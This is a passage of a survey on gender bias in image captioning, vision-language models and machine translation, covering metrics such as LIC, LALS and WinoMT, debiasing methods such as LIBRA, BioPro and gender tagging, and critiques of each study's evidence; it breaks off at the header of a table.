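All these measures cover only gendered words such as "man" and "woman". According to Tang and colleagues, the gendered word comes second on average in a nine-word caption, usually after "a" or "the". The words before it don't indicate gender, so mistakes about it should come mainly from the picture. Later words can also depend on the gendered word. In COCO, 433 of the 2,658 captions that contain "a man in a" continue with "suit". Bhargava found that a captioning program had learned this pattern so well that it described men in a bathroom, at a laptop and with a phone as "in a suit and tie", although none of them wore one.

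Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, proposed a measure of this kind of bias, called LIC. They hide the gendered words in a set of captions and train a separate program, a classifier, to guess the person's gender from what remains. "A ___ in a white dress holding an umbrella" is easy to guess. The score for a set of N captions is

(1/N) × Σ s × [the guess is right],

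where s is the classifier's confidence in its guess and the bracket is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. If the remaining words reveal nothing, the classifier is right half the time with a confidence of 0.5, which gives 0.25, or 25 on the paper's scale. LIC is the score for the program's captions minus the score for human captions of the same pictures. The human captions are a necessary comparison because the men and women in COCO really do differ in clothing and activities, and an accurate caption will mention some of this. Hirota and colleagues also remove from the human captions any words that the program never uses, since people have a richer vocabulary.

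They tested nine captioning programs, including the Equalizer and its original. OSCAR was one of the best captioning programs at the time.

| Program | Gender error (%) | Score, program's captions | Score, human captions | LIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.9 | 46.7 | 39.5 | 7.2 |
| Equalizer | 7.7 | 51.3 | 39.5 | 11.8 |
| OSCAR | 1.4 | 48.5 | 39.3 | 9.2 |

The human captions scored well above 25, and all nine programs scored higher than that. The Equalizer had the highest LIC, although it got fewer people's gender wrong than the program it was based on. The result held when Hirota and colleagues built the classifier in two other ways. General caption quality cannot explain the Equalizer's higher LIC, because the two programs had almost the same quality scores.

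Hirota and colleagues suggest that the effort to get gender right leads the Equalizer to add words strongly associated with that gender, even for things that are not in the picture. Their direct evidence for this is weak, since a measure of how far gender influences the objects a caption mentions rose only from 0.17 to 0.20. Part of the increase in LIC may be a side effect of correcting gender errors. When a program mistakes a woman for a man, the stereotyped words that follow also point to a man and mislead the classifier. Once the program gets her gender right, the stereotyped words point to a woman, and the classifier guesses correctly. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because OSCAR made far fewer gender errors than the Equalizer and still had a lower LIC.

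Covering the object most closely tied to gender in each picture lowered OSCAR's score from 48.5 to 46.2. Covering the person lowered it to 39.7, and covering both lowered it to 39.0. Hirota and colleagues conclude that much of the remaining bias comes from what the program has learned about language. Some of it could also come from the rest of the picture, since a ski slope or a kitchen counter is still visible when the person and one object are covered.

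A later method, LIBRA, addresses both the gendered word and the words around it. *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* (2023) reports that LIBRA lowered LIC for every captioning program it was applied to. When "little" appeared with a gendered word in OSCAR's captions, it was about women or girls 91 percent of the time, and LIBRA reduced this to 60 percent. It also changed "suit" to "jacket" in one caption of a man. LIBRA still got some people's gender wrong.

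### Should a caption say "person"?

Burns and colleagues treat "person" as the right answer when a picture does not show someone's gender. Companies that caption pictures for blind users face the harder question of whether to name a gender when the picture does seem to show one.

Facebook had two reasons for leaving gender out. Its researchers, quoted by Hanley and colleagues, wrote that gender is "more complex, personal, and culture-dependent" than a photograph may show. They also worried that a blind user who trusted a wrong description might make an embarrassing comment about a friend's picture. A wrong description can also seriously harm the person described. For *It's Complicated* (2021), Bennett, Gleason and colleagues interviewed 25 people who use screen readers, programs that read text aloud. All were nonbinary, transgender or people of color. Nine of the 11 nonbinary and transgender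 participants said that being misrepresented had hurt them significantly. One, who had put a lot of time and effort into teaching people to write image descriptions, was later misgendered in such descriptions.

The same participants, however, wanted more information about other people's appearance. Eleven argued that whatever a sighted person can see should be available to blind people too. One man got into an online argument with an activist who told him he was behaving like a typical man toward a woman. He had not known she was a woman, though her photograph would have suggested it to anyone who could see it. But some participants worried that if every description mentions race, gender and disability, readers may pay more attention to these than a sighted person would.

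Museums have settled on naming gender only in some cases, according to Hanley and colleagues. The Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago uses "person" by default and names a gender only if it is "clearly evident and verifiable". The Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York also names gender when it is "clearly performed". A curator can look up who the subject of a portrait was, but Facebook received about 350 million pictures a day and could not check them this way. It considered showing how confident the program was about each item, but users found that cumbersome.

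Microsoft lets developers who use its captioning service choose whether captions specify gender. According to Microsoft's *Image captions (version 4.0)*, captions contain words such as "man" and "girl" by default, but a setting replaces them with "person". Microsoft's *Overview* of generating image descriptions acknowledges that captions sometimes label a "male-identifying person" as a woman and recommends the version with the neutral setting. The setting does not always remove gendered words. In *Bug for gender neutral caption*, a user called mm reported that it had produced "a person with her eyes closed".

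That caption is an obvious failure, but a caption can also suggest a gender without gendered words. Facebook's list of permitted terms left out "man" and "woman" but included "beard" and "jewelry". Readers can guess a gender from these words, and will sometimes be wrong. Still, "a person with a beard" describes something visible and leaves the conclusion to the reader, which is close to what some blind users in earlier studies preferred. The LIC results show that this approach is limited, because it works only if the beard or suit is in the picture, and captioning programs have added suits that were not there.

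Developers have not settled on neutral wording. Be My AI, an app that describes pictures for blind people, names the gender and approximate age of the people in them. Participants in *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) valued this detail, but eight of them had encountered inaccurate or insensitive descriptions of people, particularly of their gender and age. For these users, captions that name a gender in clear cases and say "person" in doubtful ones would be more useful than captions that always or never name it. The program would have to distinguish the two kinds of case, and the Equalizer has a mixed record at this. When Burns and colleagues used the majority of the five human captions as the standard, it matched the annotators' choice between "man", "woman" and a neutral word better than the other programs did. But it also did not give the gender of many men whom nearly every annotator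 had called men.

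## Vision-language models: clear pictures, faceless figures and pronouns

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, so it can caption a picture or answer questions about it. These models now rarely get a person's gender wrong when the picture shows it clearly, but several still heavily favor one gender when a picture shows two people or hides the person's face and body.

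### Captions of clear pictures

Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, tested six models whose parameters anyone can download. Their main captioning test uses COCO pictures of a single person whose gender the human captions and a separate label agree on, with 1,065 men and 1,065 women. They measure bias as

gap = error rate for men − error rate for women,

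so a negative gap means more errors about women. The sign is the opposite of the one for a gender gap in accuracy, which is positive when a program does better on men.

The gaps ranged from −1.7 to 0.2 points. Idefics3 had the largest, getting 19 women and one man wrong. In 2018, Burns and colleagues' original program labeled 34.1 percent of women as men. The comparison somewhat favors the newer models, because Xiang and colleagues left out pictures with conflicting labels, while the 2018 test included them.

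The new test, like the 2018 one, counts a caption with no gender word as correct. Phi-3.5-vision made one error in 2,130 captions but mentioned a gender in only 21 percent of them. InternVL3.5 mentioned one in 55 percent, Idefics3 in 73, Qwen3-VL in 77 and MiniCPM-o 2.6 in 91. MiniCPM's result is the most impressive because the model usually named a gender and was wrong only 11 times.

Four of these five models named women's gender more often than men's. InternVL3.5 did so 60 percent of the time for women and 49 percent for men. The error rate does not measure this difference, which may reflect a mild male default where the models more often call a man "a person".

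Xiang and colleagues report that the gender gap reversed for three models on a second set of captions, with each model doing worse on women in one set and on men in the other. The second set has only 119 pictures of each gender, and each of these models had a gap there of 0.84 points, or one picture, so the reversals are too small to mean anything.

### "His" or "her" for a person at work

VisoGender, a dataset that Siobhan Mackenzie Hall and colleagues published in 2023, pairs pictures of people in 23 occupations with phrases that contain a pronoun. It has equal numbers of men and women. Some pictures show the worker alone, with a phrase such as "the doctor and her stethoscope". Others include a second person, as in "the doctor and her patient". Xiang and colleagues gave each model the picture and the words "The doctor and", then checked whether "his" or "her" was the more probable next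 word.

When the picture shows two people, the model has to work out which one is the doctor before it can use that person's appearance. This resembles coreference resolution, except that the evidence is in the picture. The test also compares only "his" and "her", so the model cannot stay neutral as it can in a caption.

Without any examples to learn from, the models produced these results, in percentage points for the gaps and percent for the error rates (some gaps differ by 0.1 because of rounding):

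| Model | Gap, COCO captions | Gap, one person | Gap, two people | Men wrong, two people | Women wrong, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | −0.9 | −2.9 | −8.9 | 11.1 | 20.0 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −0.1 | −27.5 | −45.4 | 0.8 | 46.2 |
| Idefics3 | −1.7 | −1.4 | −8.1 | 11.9 | 20.0 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | −0.1 | 13.0 | 35.9 | 42.1 | 6.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.0 | −4.3 | −3.4 | 15.9 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 18.3 | 14.6 |

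MiniCPM and Phi each got 61 of the 256 two-person pictures wrong. MiniCPM's errors were on about 60 women and one man, while Phi's were on about 53 men and eight women. MiniCPM therefore has a strong male default and Phi a strong female default, even though their overall scores are the same.

The sizes of these errors suggest that each model may favor one pronoun and use it whenever someone of that gender is in the picture. About half the women in the two-person pictures appear with a man, so a model that wrote "his" whenever a picture included a man would be wrong about half the women and none of the men. MiniCPM's results are close to this. Phi's errors look like those of a model that writes "her" whenever a picture includes a woman. Sorting the errors by the second person's gender would test this explanation. It cannot account for all the errors, because MiniCPM was also wrong about 28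 percent of the women who were alone.

### How examples push the guess

Users often show a model a few worked examples before the real question, a technique called in-context learning. Xiang and colleagues gave the models up to eight examples, showing only men, only women, alternating men and women, or people chosen at random. They repeated each condition with five different draws. With two-person pictures, the average gaps were as follows:

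| Model | No examples | Eight men | Eight women | Four of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | −8.9 | −85.4 | 9.0 | −50.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −45.4 | −37.2 | 51.8 | 3.3 |
| Idefics3 | −8.1 | −50.9 | 32.3 | −15.4 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 35.9 | −30.5 | 66.5 | 14.8 |
| InternVL3.5 | −3.4 | −57.4 | 54.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 3.6 | −64.0 | 41.7 | −10.7 |

Examples of women pushed all six models toward "her", and examples of men pushed five toward "his". The exception was MiniCPM, which already leaned strongly toward "his". Most of the added mistakes involved the gender missing from the examples. After eight examples of men, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5 percent of women and 0.2 percent of men. Balanced examples did not reliably remove the bias, and Qwen-VL still had a gap of about 50 points with them.

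InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, the two newest models, had the smallest gaps when given no examples, but eight examples of one gender moved each by 38 to 68 points.

The effect of the examples is clearest in MiniCPM. Two random examples cut its error rate on pictures of women alone from 27.5 to 0.6 percent, so the original errors probably came from the unfamiliar task and not from an inability to recognize women. In the two-person pictures, the same kind of help only lowered the overall error rate from 23.8 to 22.4 percent, but the gap swung from −45 to 37 points. The model still could not tell who the doctor was in many pictures, and the examples only changed which pronoun it defaulted to. This fits the hypothesis that programs rely on what was common in their training data when other evidence is weak, with the examples acting as a tiny training set. A simpler possibility is that the models were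 repeating the latest pronoun, as Trinley and colleagues found that text-only models often do.

The effect was much smaller in captions, where the pictures were clear. After eight examples of men, Phi got the gender wrong for 2.3 percent of women and 0.4 percent of men. After eight examples of women, it got the gender wrong for 0.8 percent of women and 2.9 percent of men. The examples also raised the share of Phi's captions that named a gender from 21 percent to about 90 percent, presumably because every example caption contained a gender word. The gender of the examples hardly affected Qwen3-VL's captions.

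The effect disappeared when the answer did not require a gender word. Xiang and colleagues asked three of the models questions such as whether "this person" was sitting or standing. Changing the examples changed the gap in wrong answers by at most 1.8 points. The examples therefore seem to affect which gender words a model chooses rather than what it recognizes in the picture generally.

Developers often automatically pick the examples that most closely resemble the new picture. This did not help, because the COCO pictures available as examples showed twice as many men as women. With eight examples chosen this way, Phi's gap in captions was about −2.3 points, slightly worse than with examples of men only. Choosing from a balanced collection recovered only part of the difference. A standard score for how well a caption matches its picture hardly changed in any of these conditions.

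As a remedy, Xiang and colleagues also propose keeping the example captions but replacing the photographs with pictures that an image generator makes from the captions. The models then named a gender less often. To check whether this explained the whole improvement, the researchers looked only at captions that named one. Phi's gap after eight examples of women fell from 2.5 points to 1.6 with one generator and to 1.9 with the other. Most other gaps changed by less than half a point, and a few widened. The researchers tested the remedy on COCO captions, where the gaps were already small, so it is unclear whether it would help with two-person pictures.

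### Guessing the gender of faceless figures

All the people in these tests have a recorded gender that a model can get right or wrong. Marin-Llobet and colleagues instead studied pictures that do not show the person's gender. They used an image generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to make more than 800 pictures of people in 15 occupations, either faceless or with obscured features. One person checked every picture and removed those with visible signs of gender.

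They then gave four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters two instructions, the first of which was to describe what the person was doing. Two versions of Qwen and one of InternVL used gender-neutral words almost every time. The fourth model, LLaVA, sometimes added a gender, usually male. It called 80 percent of delivery drivers men, in line with the stereotype, but it also called 57 percent of cleaners men, despite the stereotype that cleaners are women.

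The second instruction was to guess "male" or "female" in one word. The neutrality of the other three models ended there. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each model labeled male, for ten of the occupations:

| Occupation | Women in US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7.0 | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
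| Scientist | 49.4 | 88 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Librarian | 84.9 | 63 | 52 | 78 | 77 |
| Cleaner | 86.4 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87.3 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Babysitter | 93.2 | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98.0 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

The models have a strong male default, but their labels also vary by job. All four labeled most makeup artists female, and three did the same for nurses. These differences do not closely follow the share of men who work in each job, however, since every model labeled cleaners male more often than it did pilots.

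Marin-Llobet and colleagues also had Qwen2-VL list its reasons before guessing gender. For a florist, it wrote that flower shops are "typically associated with women", added that the job is not gender-specific, and guessed male. The researchers take this to mean that the model recognizes the stereotype and overrides it, though a written explanation is weak evidence of that.

They argue that a simple majority of men in the training data would not easily explain such a consistent default, because some of these occupations are unlikely to be mostly male in that data. This kind of result would count against the job-by-job version of the hypothesis, as the kitchen captions did in 2018. It would be stronger with a count of the men and women who appear as hairdressers or cleaners in the models' training pictures, since employment figures are a poor substitute.

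### Female associations that fade before the answer

To find out whether the models' internal processing leans the same way as their guesses, Marin-Llobet and colleagues devised a measure called LALS, short for Latent Association Leaning Score. A vision-language model divides a picture into small patches and represents each as a list of numbers, which changes as it passes through the model's layers. At any layer, the researchers convert a patch's numbers into a form they can compare with the model's representations of words. They find the 20 closest words in a balanced list of female words such as "mother" and male ones such as "father". The patch's score is

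LALS = (1/k) × Σ g,

where k is 20 and g is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. If 14 of the closest words are female and six are male, the score is 0.4. The score for a whole picture is the average over the 5 percent of patches with the strongest scores in either direction.

In a test on a kitchen scene, the measure was close to zero for the empty kitchen. Adding a man produced male scores in the patches that showed him, and adding a woman produced female ones. Randomly reassigning the words to the two genders removed 98 percent of the signal.

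In the faceless pictures, the scores followed three patterns. Firefighters and construction workers scored as male from the early layers to the last, usually more strongly toward the end. Nurses and makeup artists scored as female throughout, but their scores peaked about three quarters of the way through and then partly declined. Florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers also scored as female in the middle layers, but their scores then fell sharply, sometimes to the male side of zero. The decline was mildest in LLaVA.

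Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the late layers as a filter that lets male associations through and suppresses female ones. A simpler explanation for the curves may be that the late layers shift every picture toward the male words by a similar amount. Male scores would then grow and female scores would shrink, without any process that singles out female associations. Only jobs with a very strong female association would stay on the female side, which is roughly what happened. Under either explanation, the model seems to add a general preference for "male" to whatever it associates with the job.

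A version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning showed a milder form of the same decline in female associations, so instruction tuning did not create it. When the researchers gave the model only the names of occupations, without pictures, female associations grew stronger in the late layers, so the decline appears only when the model processes a picture.

They also tested whether the middle layers affect the answer at all. Let h be a patch's numbers at layer 16 and d a direction of length 1 that separates female words from male ones. They replaced h with

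h − (h·d)d,

which removes the part of h that lies along d. The share of nurses whom Qwen2-VL labeled female fell from 65 to 30 percent, and the share of preschool teachers from 60 to 40. In a second experiment, adding a female direction at the middle layers raised the share of female guesses from about 22 to 100 percent across three occupations, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The female association in the middle layers does influence the answer, then. These experiments do not show which part of the model weakens it later, and the researchers don't offer them as a remedy, since a model that always answers "female" has only exchanged one default for another.

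The color of a person's clothes also changed the scores. Giving a construction worker a pink hat instead of a blue one cut the male score by about half, and giving a nurse pink scrubs instead of blue more than doubled the female score. Because nothing else in the picture changed, this is unusually clear evidence that a model uses a contextual cue. However, the researchers tested this on only one model and measured its internal scores, not its guesses.

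### Does a forced guess show harm?

The faceless figures are generated images, and the generator may have given them builds that look more male than female. Only one person checked the pictures and might have missed this. If so, some of the male guesses would be a response to the picture rather than a default. Marin-Llobet and colleagues repeated part of the study with real photographs, but used only ten per condition. The layer-by-layer scores for construction workers closely matched those for the generated pictures. For nurses, the match was weaker and not statistically significant, and that set also contained doctors.

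People who use these models rarely ask for the gender of someone they cannot see, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues call the forced guess "a controlled probe", not a deployment scenario. But some ordinary uses do require a choice. A model describing a faceless hairdresser in Spanish, like a translator, has to pick "peluquero" or "peluquera" or find a neutral phrase.

The researchers are more concerned about systems that don't use the model's text output, such as image search, which can compare pictures using the model's internal numbers. In a first test, 70 to 80 percent of the clearly gendered pictures closest to the faceless florists and preschool teachers showed women. A search system might therefore inherit a female stereotype from a model that guesses "male" when prompted. But the comparison pictures showed women indoors in service jobs and men outdoors in physical ones, so the pictures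 may have matched on setting rather than gender.

Neither this study nor the one by Xiang and colleagues included the leading commercial models of 2026. The pattern across model sizes and generations is too uneven to predict how those models would do.

### Neutral wording only where gender is hidden

Some models guess a person's gender without being pressed to, even when describing real photographs. *BioPro* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used COCO pictures that annotators had labeled either with a clear gender or as "unsure", for example because the person had their back to the camera. LLaVA-1.5 used gendered words in 36.2 percent of its captions for the unsure pictures, and LLaVA-NeXT, the LLaVA model in the faceless-figure study, did so in 15.9 percent.

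BioPro is a method for removing these guesses without retraining the model or changing its captions of clear pictures. Lin and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of generated pictures that differed only in the person's gender, and subtracted the model's representation of one picture from its representation of the other. The main directions in these differences represent gender. BioPro removes the part of a new picture's representation that lies along these directions, the same operation that Marin-Llobet and colleagues used at layer 16.

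It does this only if that part is small. Pictures with a plainly visible man or woman tend to have a large gender component, and unclear pictures a smaller one. Lin and colleagues therefore set a cutoff that would catch as many unclear pictures and as few clear ones as possible. They compared BioPro with LIBRA, the earlier captioning remedy, and with two prompts that told the model not to name a gender when it was unclear. The figures are the percentages of captions with gendered words:

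| Method | LLaVA-1.5, unsure | LLaVA-1.5, clear | LLaVA-NeXT, unsure | LLaVA-NeXT, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 36.2 | 80.3 | 15.9 | 72.6 |
| First prompt | 21.8 | 61.8 | 8.3 | 48.9 |
| Second prompt | 16.3 | 54.9 | 7.1 | 38.7 |
| LIBRA | 64.1 | 90.2 | 69.0 | 93.4 |
| BioPro | 23.0 | 68.7 | 12.3 | 64.1 |
| BioPro without the cutoff | 20.3 | 61.9 | 11.3 | 55.5 |

The prompts removed more guesses than BioPro but also far more gendered words from captions of clear pictures. LIBRA made the models guess much more often, perhaps because its designers built it to correct gendered words and not to withhold them. To combine the two aims, Lin and colleagues calculate

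√(U² + (C − C₀)²),

where U is the percentage for unsure pictures, C the percentage for clear ones and C₀ the unchanged model's percentage for clear ones. Lower is better. BioPro had the best score on both models, 25.7 against 36.2 for the unchanged LLaVA-1.5 and 14.9 against 15.9 for the unchanged LLaVA-NeXT.

This score weights the two kinds of picture equally, but clear pictures are about three times as common in the test. At these rates, BioPro would remove roughly 225 guesses from LLaVA-1.5's captions of the unclear pictures and about 620 gendered words from its captions of the clear ones. For LLaVA-NeXT, the numbers would be about 60 and 460. Some of the lost words may have been wrong, since the test only measures whether a caption names a gender. Even so, captions of clear pictures would lose more gendered words than the method's aim suggests, as they did with the Equalizer.

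### Which part of the model to change

BioPro and the experiments at layer 16 both depend on choosing a suitable place to intervene. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind WinoBias, tested whether measurements of a model's layers can guide that choice. They asked eight models questions such as whether there was a female nurse in a photograph, then changed "female" to "male". While a model processed the second question, they partly replaced one layer's activations with those from the first and measured how much the model's answer changed.

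In LLaVA-1.5, replacing activations in the last language layer accounted for 65 percent of the total effect of changing the gender word, compared with 33 percent for the first. The layers that process the picture accounted for about 35 percent each. This is puzzling because those layers don't receive the question, so their activations should be identical for both questions and exchanging them should change nothing. The measure may therefore include something other than the effect of gender. The stronger result for the late language layers is easier to accept, but it comes from yes-or-no questions that already name a gender, which is a different task from captioning.

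Zhao and colleagues then intervened at six layers of LLaVA-1.5 to reduce its bias. The correlation between the effect they had measured at each layer and the reduction in bias was only 0.33, which with six layers could easily be chance. Intervening at the layer with the second-largest measured effect produced almost no change in bias, while intervening at layers that process the picture produced large reductions despite their small measured effects.

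## Machine translation tested with coreference sentences

A captioning model has to determine a person's gender from a picture, while a program translating from English usually has to determine it from a pronoun elsewhere in the sentence, which requires working out whom the pronoun refers to. For this reason, Stanovsky and colleagues turned the Winogender and WinoBias sentences into a translation test called WinoMT in 2019. Researchers have used it and adapted it to other languages since then.

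### From "her" to "la doctora"

To translate "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation" into Spanish, a system must link "her" to the doctor before it can choose "la doctora". The translation has to begin with "el" or "la", so its first word depends on the eighth word of the English. If a system instead bases the doctor's gender on the job and writes "El doctor", the rest of the sentence doesn't correct the error. The Spanish pronoun "le" is used for both men and women, so a reader would not learn that the doctor was a woman.

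The English doesn't specify the nurse's gender, so "la enfermera" and "el enfermero" are equally faithful translations. According to Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, systems often pick the form that is most common in their training data, which for a nurse in Spanish is the feminine. Their system, built at Apple, produces every grammatically correct gendered version so that the user can choose.

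When the source is Basque, almost no job title has a gendered pronoun to indicate the person's gender. Murillo and colleagues translated WinoMT into Basque and removed the duplicates this created, which left 1,827 sentences. Their score is 0 if a system uses the feminine as often as local employment figures would suggest and 1 if it does so twice as often. They found a general preference for the masculine among systems that included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate. This result can't show whether a system would have followed a gendered pronoun if the source had contained one.

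### How WinoMT reads a translation

WinoMT has 3,888 English sentences and needs no human translations for comparison, because it checks only the gender of the noun that the pronoun refers to. One program matches the words of the English sentence with those of the translation, finding, for example, that "the doctor" became "el doctor". A second program, different for each language, works out the gender of the translated noun from its article or ending. In Arabic, it looks for a single letter that marks the feminine.

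Stanovsky and colleagues tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Amazon Translate and SYSTRAN on up to eight languages each, along with two academic systems, one for French and one for German. They report accuracy, the gender gap and the stereotype gap, with both gaps measured in F1. These are the results for two of the commercial systems:

| Into | Google: accuracy | Google: gender gap | Google: stereotype gap | Microsoft: accuracy | Microsoft: gender gap | Microsoft: stereotype gap |
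|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 53.1 | 23.4 | 21.3 | 47.3 | 36.8 | 23.2 |
| French | 63.6 | 6.4 | 26.7 | 44.7 | 36.4 | 29.7 |
| Italian | 39.6 | 32.9 | 21.5 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 17.0 |
| Russian | 37.7 | 36.8 | 11.4 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 8.5 |
| Ukrainian | 38.4 | 43.6 | 10.8 | 41.3 | 46.9 | 11.8 |
| Hebrew | 53.7 | 7.9 | 37.8 | 48.1 | 14.9 | 32.9 |
| Arabic | 48.5 | 43.7 | 16.1 | 47.3 | 48.3 | 13.4 |
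| German | 59.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 74.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 |

The accuracies look worse than they are, because 240 of the sentences use "they" and a translation with a masculine or feminine noun counts as wrong there. Later figures from Manna and colleagues bear this out. Llama 2 was right about 80.8 percent of men and 23.3 percent of women in their Italian test, and if it got all the "they" sentences wrong, its overall accuracy should be

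(3,648 / 3,888) × (80.8 + 23.3) / 2 = 48.8,

almost exactly the 48.9 they report. A translator that handled every "he" and "she" correctly would thus score about 94 percent, and one that always wrote the masculine about 47.

Every combination of system and language had a stereotype gap, ranging from 5.3 to 47.3 points, and all but one did better on men. The exception, Microsoft's German, did equally well on men and women overall but had a stereotype gap of 30.2 points. SYSTRAN's Arabic had a gender gap of 49.4 points and a stereotype gap of only 5.3. The Slavic languages and Arabic in the table had large gender gaps and fairly small stereotype gaps, much like the Hindi translations.

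### Errors in the automatic reading

Several accuracies in the table are below 47 percent, which is lower than a translator would score if it never used a feminine noun. This is probably because the reading method found no gender in some translations, which also counts as an error. Manna and colleagues report that this happened in 9 to 13 percent of the Italian translations they scored. Some of those translations were incoherent or left the person out, but in others the method may have failed to detect the gender of a correct noun.

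To check the method, Stanovsky and colleagues had two native speakers per language mark the gender in 100 translations from each system. The automatic readings agreed with theirs 87 percent of the time on average, and the speakers agreed with each other 90 percent of the time. Some of the automatic errors occur because spelling can hide gender. French and Italian shorten the article to "l'" for both genders, and the Hebrew words for a male and a female baker are spelled the same without vowel marks.

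A harder problem is that some nouns have only one form. Spanish "sastre" (tailor) and French "soldat" (soldier) have no feminine, so WinoMT counts an error where the translator had no other form to use. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025), the feminine of some Russian job titles can sound derogatory, and a careful human translator might avoid it. When the job is also mostly male, a missing or avoided feminine inflates both the stereotype gap and the gender gap. But this can hardly explain Microsoft's German result, since German forms feminine job titles freely.

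### Telling the translator the person's gender

A translation system can get a female doctor's gender wrong because it fails to detect that she is a woman, or because it detects this but doesn't use it in the translation. Stanovsky and colleagues roughly separated these errors by adding "pretty" before the job title when the person was a woman and "handsome" when the person was a man. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1 to 63.5 percent in Spanish, from 37.7 to 48.9 percent in Russian and from 38.4 to 42.9 percent in Ukrainian.

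In one example, Google Translate rendered a baker who "always messes up the kitchen" as the masculine "el panadero", although it translated the "she" in the same sentence as "ella". When "pretty" was added before "baker", it produced the feminine "la panadera bonita". The system could already produce the feminine noun, but it needed a cue next to the noun rather than one further away. Adding such adjectives is useless as a remedy because someone must already know whom the pronoun refers to, and it replaces one stereotype with another.

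But a nearby gender cue does not always prevent errors. *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender* (2021) uses sentences like "my father is a funny nurse", which have no pronoun to resolve. Accuracy was still higher when the person's gender was the more common one in the job, and a mismatch lowered it more for women in mostly male jobs than for men in mostly female ones. In German source sentences, the noun itself often shows the gender, yet *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) found persistent bias in most of the systems it tested on German. Poor coreference resolution therefore cannot be the only cause of these errors.

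Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, went further by supplying the person's gender in a tag attached to the job title. They briefly retrained German and Spanish translation systems on a few hundred simple tagged sentences. To preserve the rest of the translation, they restricted each retrained system to versions of the original output that differed in gender.

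They also measured something WinoMT ignores, the gender of the other person. A system could score well by giving both nouns the gender of the pronoun, so that a female doctor always has a female nurse and a male doctor a male one. In the table, "spillover" is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the second person's noun also matched the pronoun:

| Extra training examples | German accuracy | German spillover | Spanish accuracy | Spanish spillover |
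|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | – | 49.6 | – |
| One person, pronoun, no tag | 82.3 | 27.4 | 66.3 | 29.7 |
| One person, pronoun and tag | 81.7 | 26.6 | 69.0 | 26.4 |
| One person, tag only | 84.1 | 24.2 | 70.9 | 13.2 |
| Two people with different tags | 77.4 | 1.1 | 80.6 | 0.3 |
| Two tagged job titles, no sentence | 80.6 | 2.0 | 83.1 | 8.7 |

The system in the second row had mostly learned to apply one gender to the whole sentence, though on WinoMT alone it would look like a success, with a gain of 22 points in German. In the first two kinds of training, the wrong person's noun matched the pronoun more often than the right person's did. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the systems were applying the gender to whichever person came first, who is the wrong one in about two thirds of the test sentences. Even when a tag was attached directly to the right word, it also affected the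 other person's noun until the training examples included a second person of another gender.

With those examples, systems could use a correct tag and mostly apply it only to the person it was meant for. Without tags in the test sentences, their accuracy fell to 57.5 percent in German and 47.9 in Spanish, slightly below where they had started. Since nobody tags ordinary text by hand, Saunders and colleagues also used a version of RoBERTa to predict whom the pronoun referred to and place the tags. Its predictions matched the human labels on 84 percent of sentences, equally often for men and women and for stereotypical and anti-stereotypical items. Translation accuracy with these tags was 79.9 percent in German and 77.7 in Spanish.

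The same method can also handle a third gender. Saunders and colleagues invented placeholder endings for whatever neutral forms a community might adopt, such as the "-e" some Spanish speakers use. The best Spanish system wrote the neutral form for 56.5 percent of the people tagged as neutral, with almost no spillover. The best German system did so for only 27.3 percent, with a spillover of 28.2 points.

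Language models can place such tags themselves. In *Can Explicit Gender Information Improve Zero-Shot Machine Translation?*, Tran, Vu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B for the gender of one person in each WinoBias sentence, and 99.34 percent of its answers were correct. This is weaker evidence of coreference resolution than it seems, because the sentences typically contain pronouns of only one gender and the question was always about the person they referred to. A model could therefore answer "female" whenever the sentence contained "she". Questions about the other person would have shown whether the model was doing this.

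They then added the answer to the translation prompt, as in "carpenter (female)". When Qwen 2.5 72B translated into Portuguese, this raised its score on COMET, an automatic estimate of translation quality, from 83.3 to 84.6, while a deliberately wrong gender lowered it to 82.3. Changes of about a point would be expected when only one noun is affected, but COMET doesn't measure gender accuracy. A language model used as a judge also preferred the translations with gender information, by margins of 18 to 40 percentage points. This is weaker evidence because the same Llama model had supplied the genders.

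### Whether the pronoun changes the translation

A translator that writes "la bibliotecaria" for a female librarian may have used "she", or it may write that for every librarian. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, therefore count a translation into Italian as correct only if the system gets both versions of a sentence right, the one with "she" and the one with "he". They call the share of such pairs minimal pair accuracy. In 2026, Manna and colleagues applied it to three language models as well, and added the test with "they" in place of "he" and "she". The figures are percentages:

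| System | Men correct | Women correct | Both versions correct | Masculine when the source has "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
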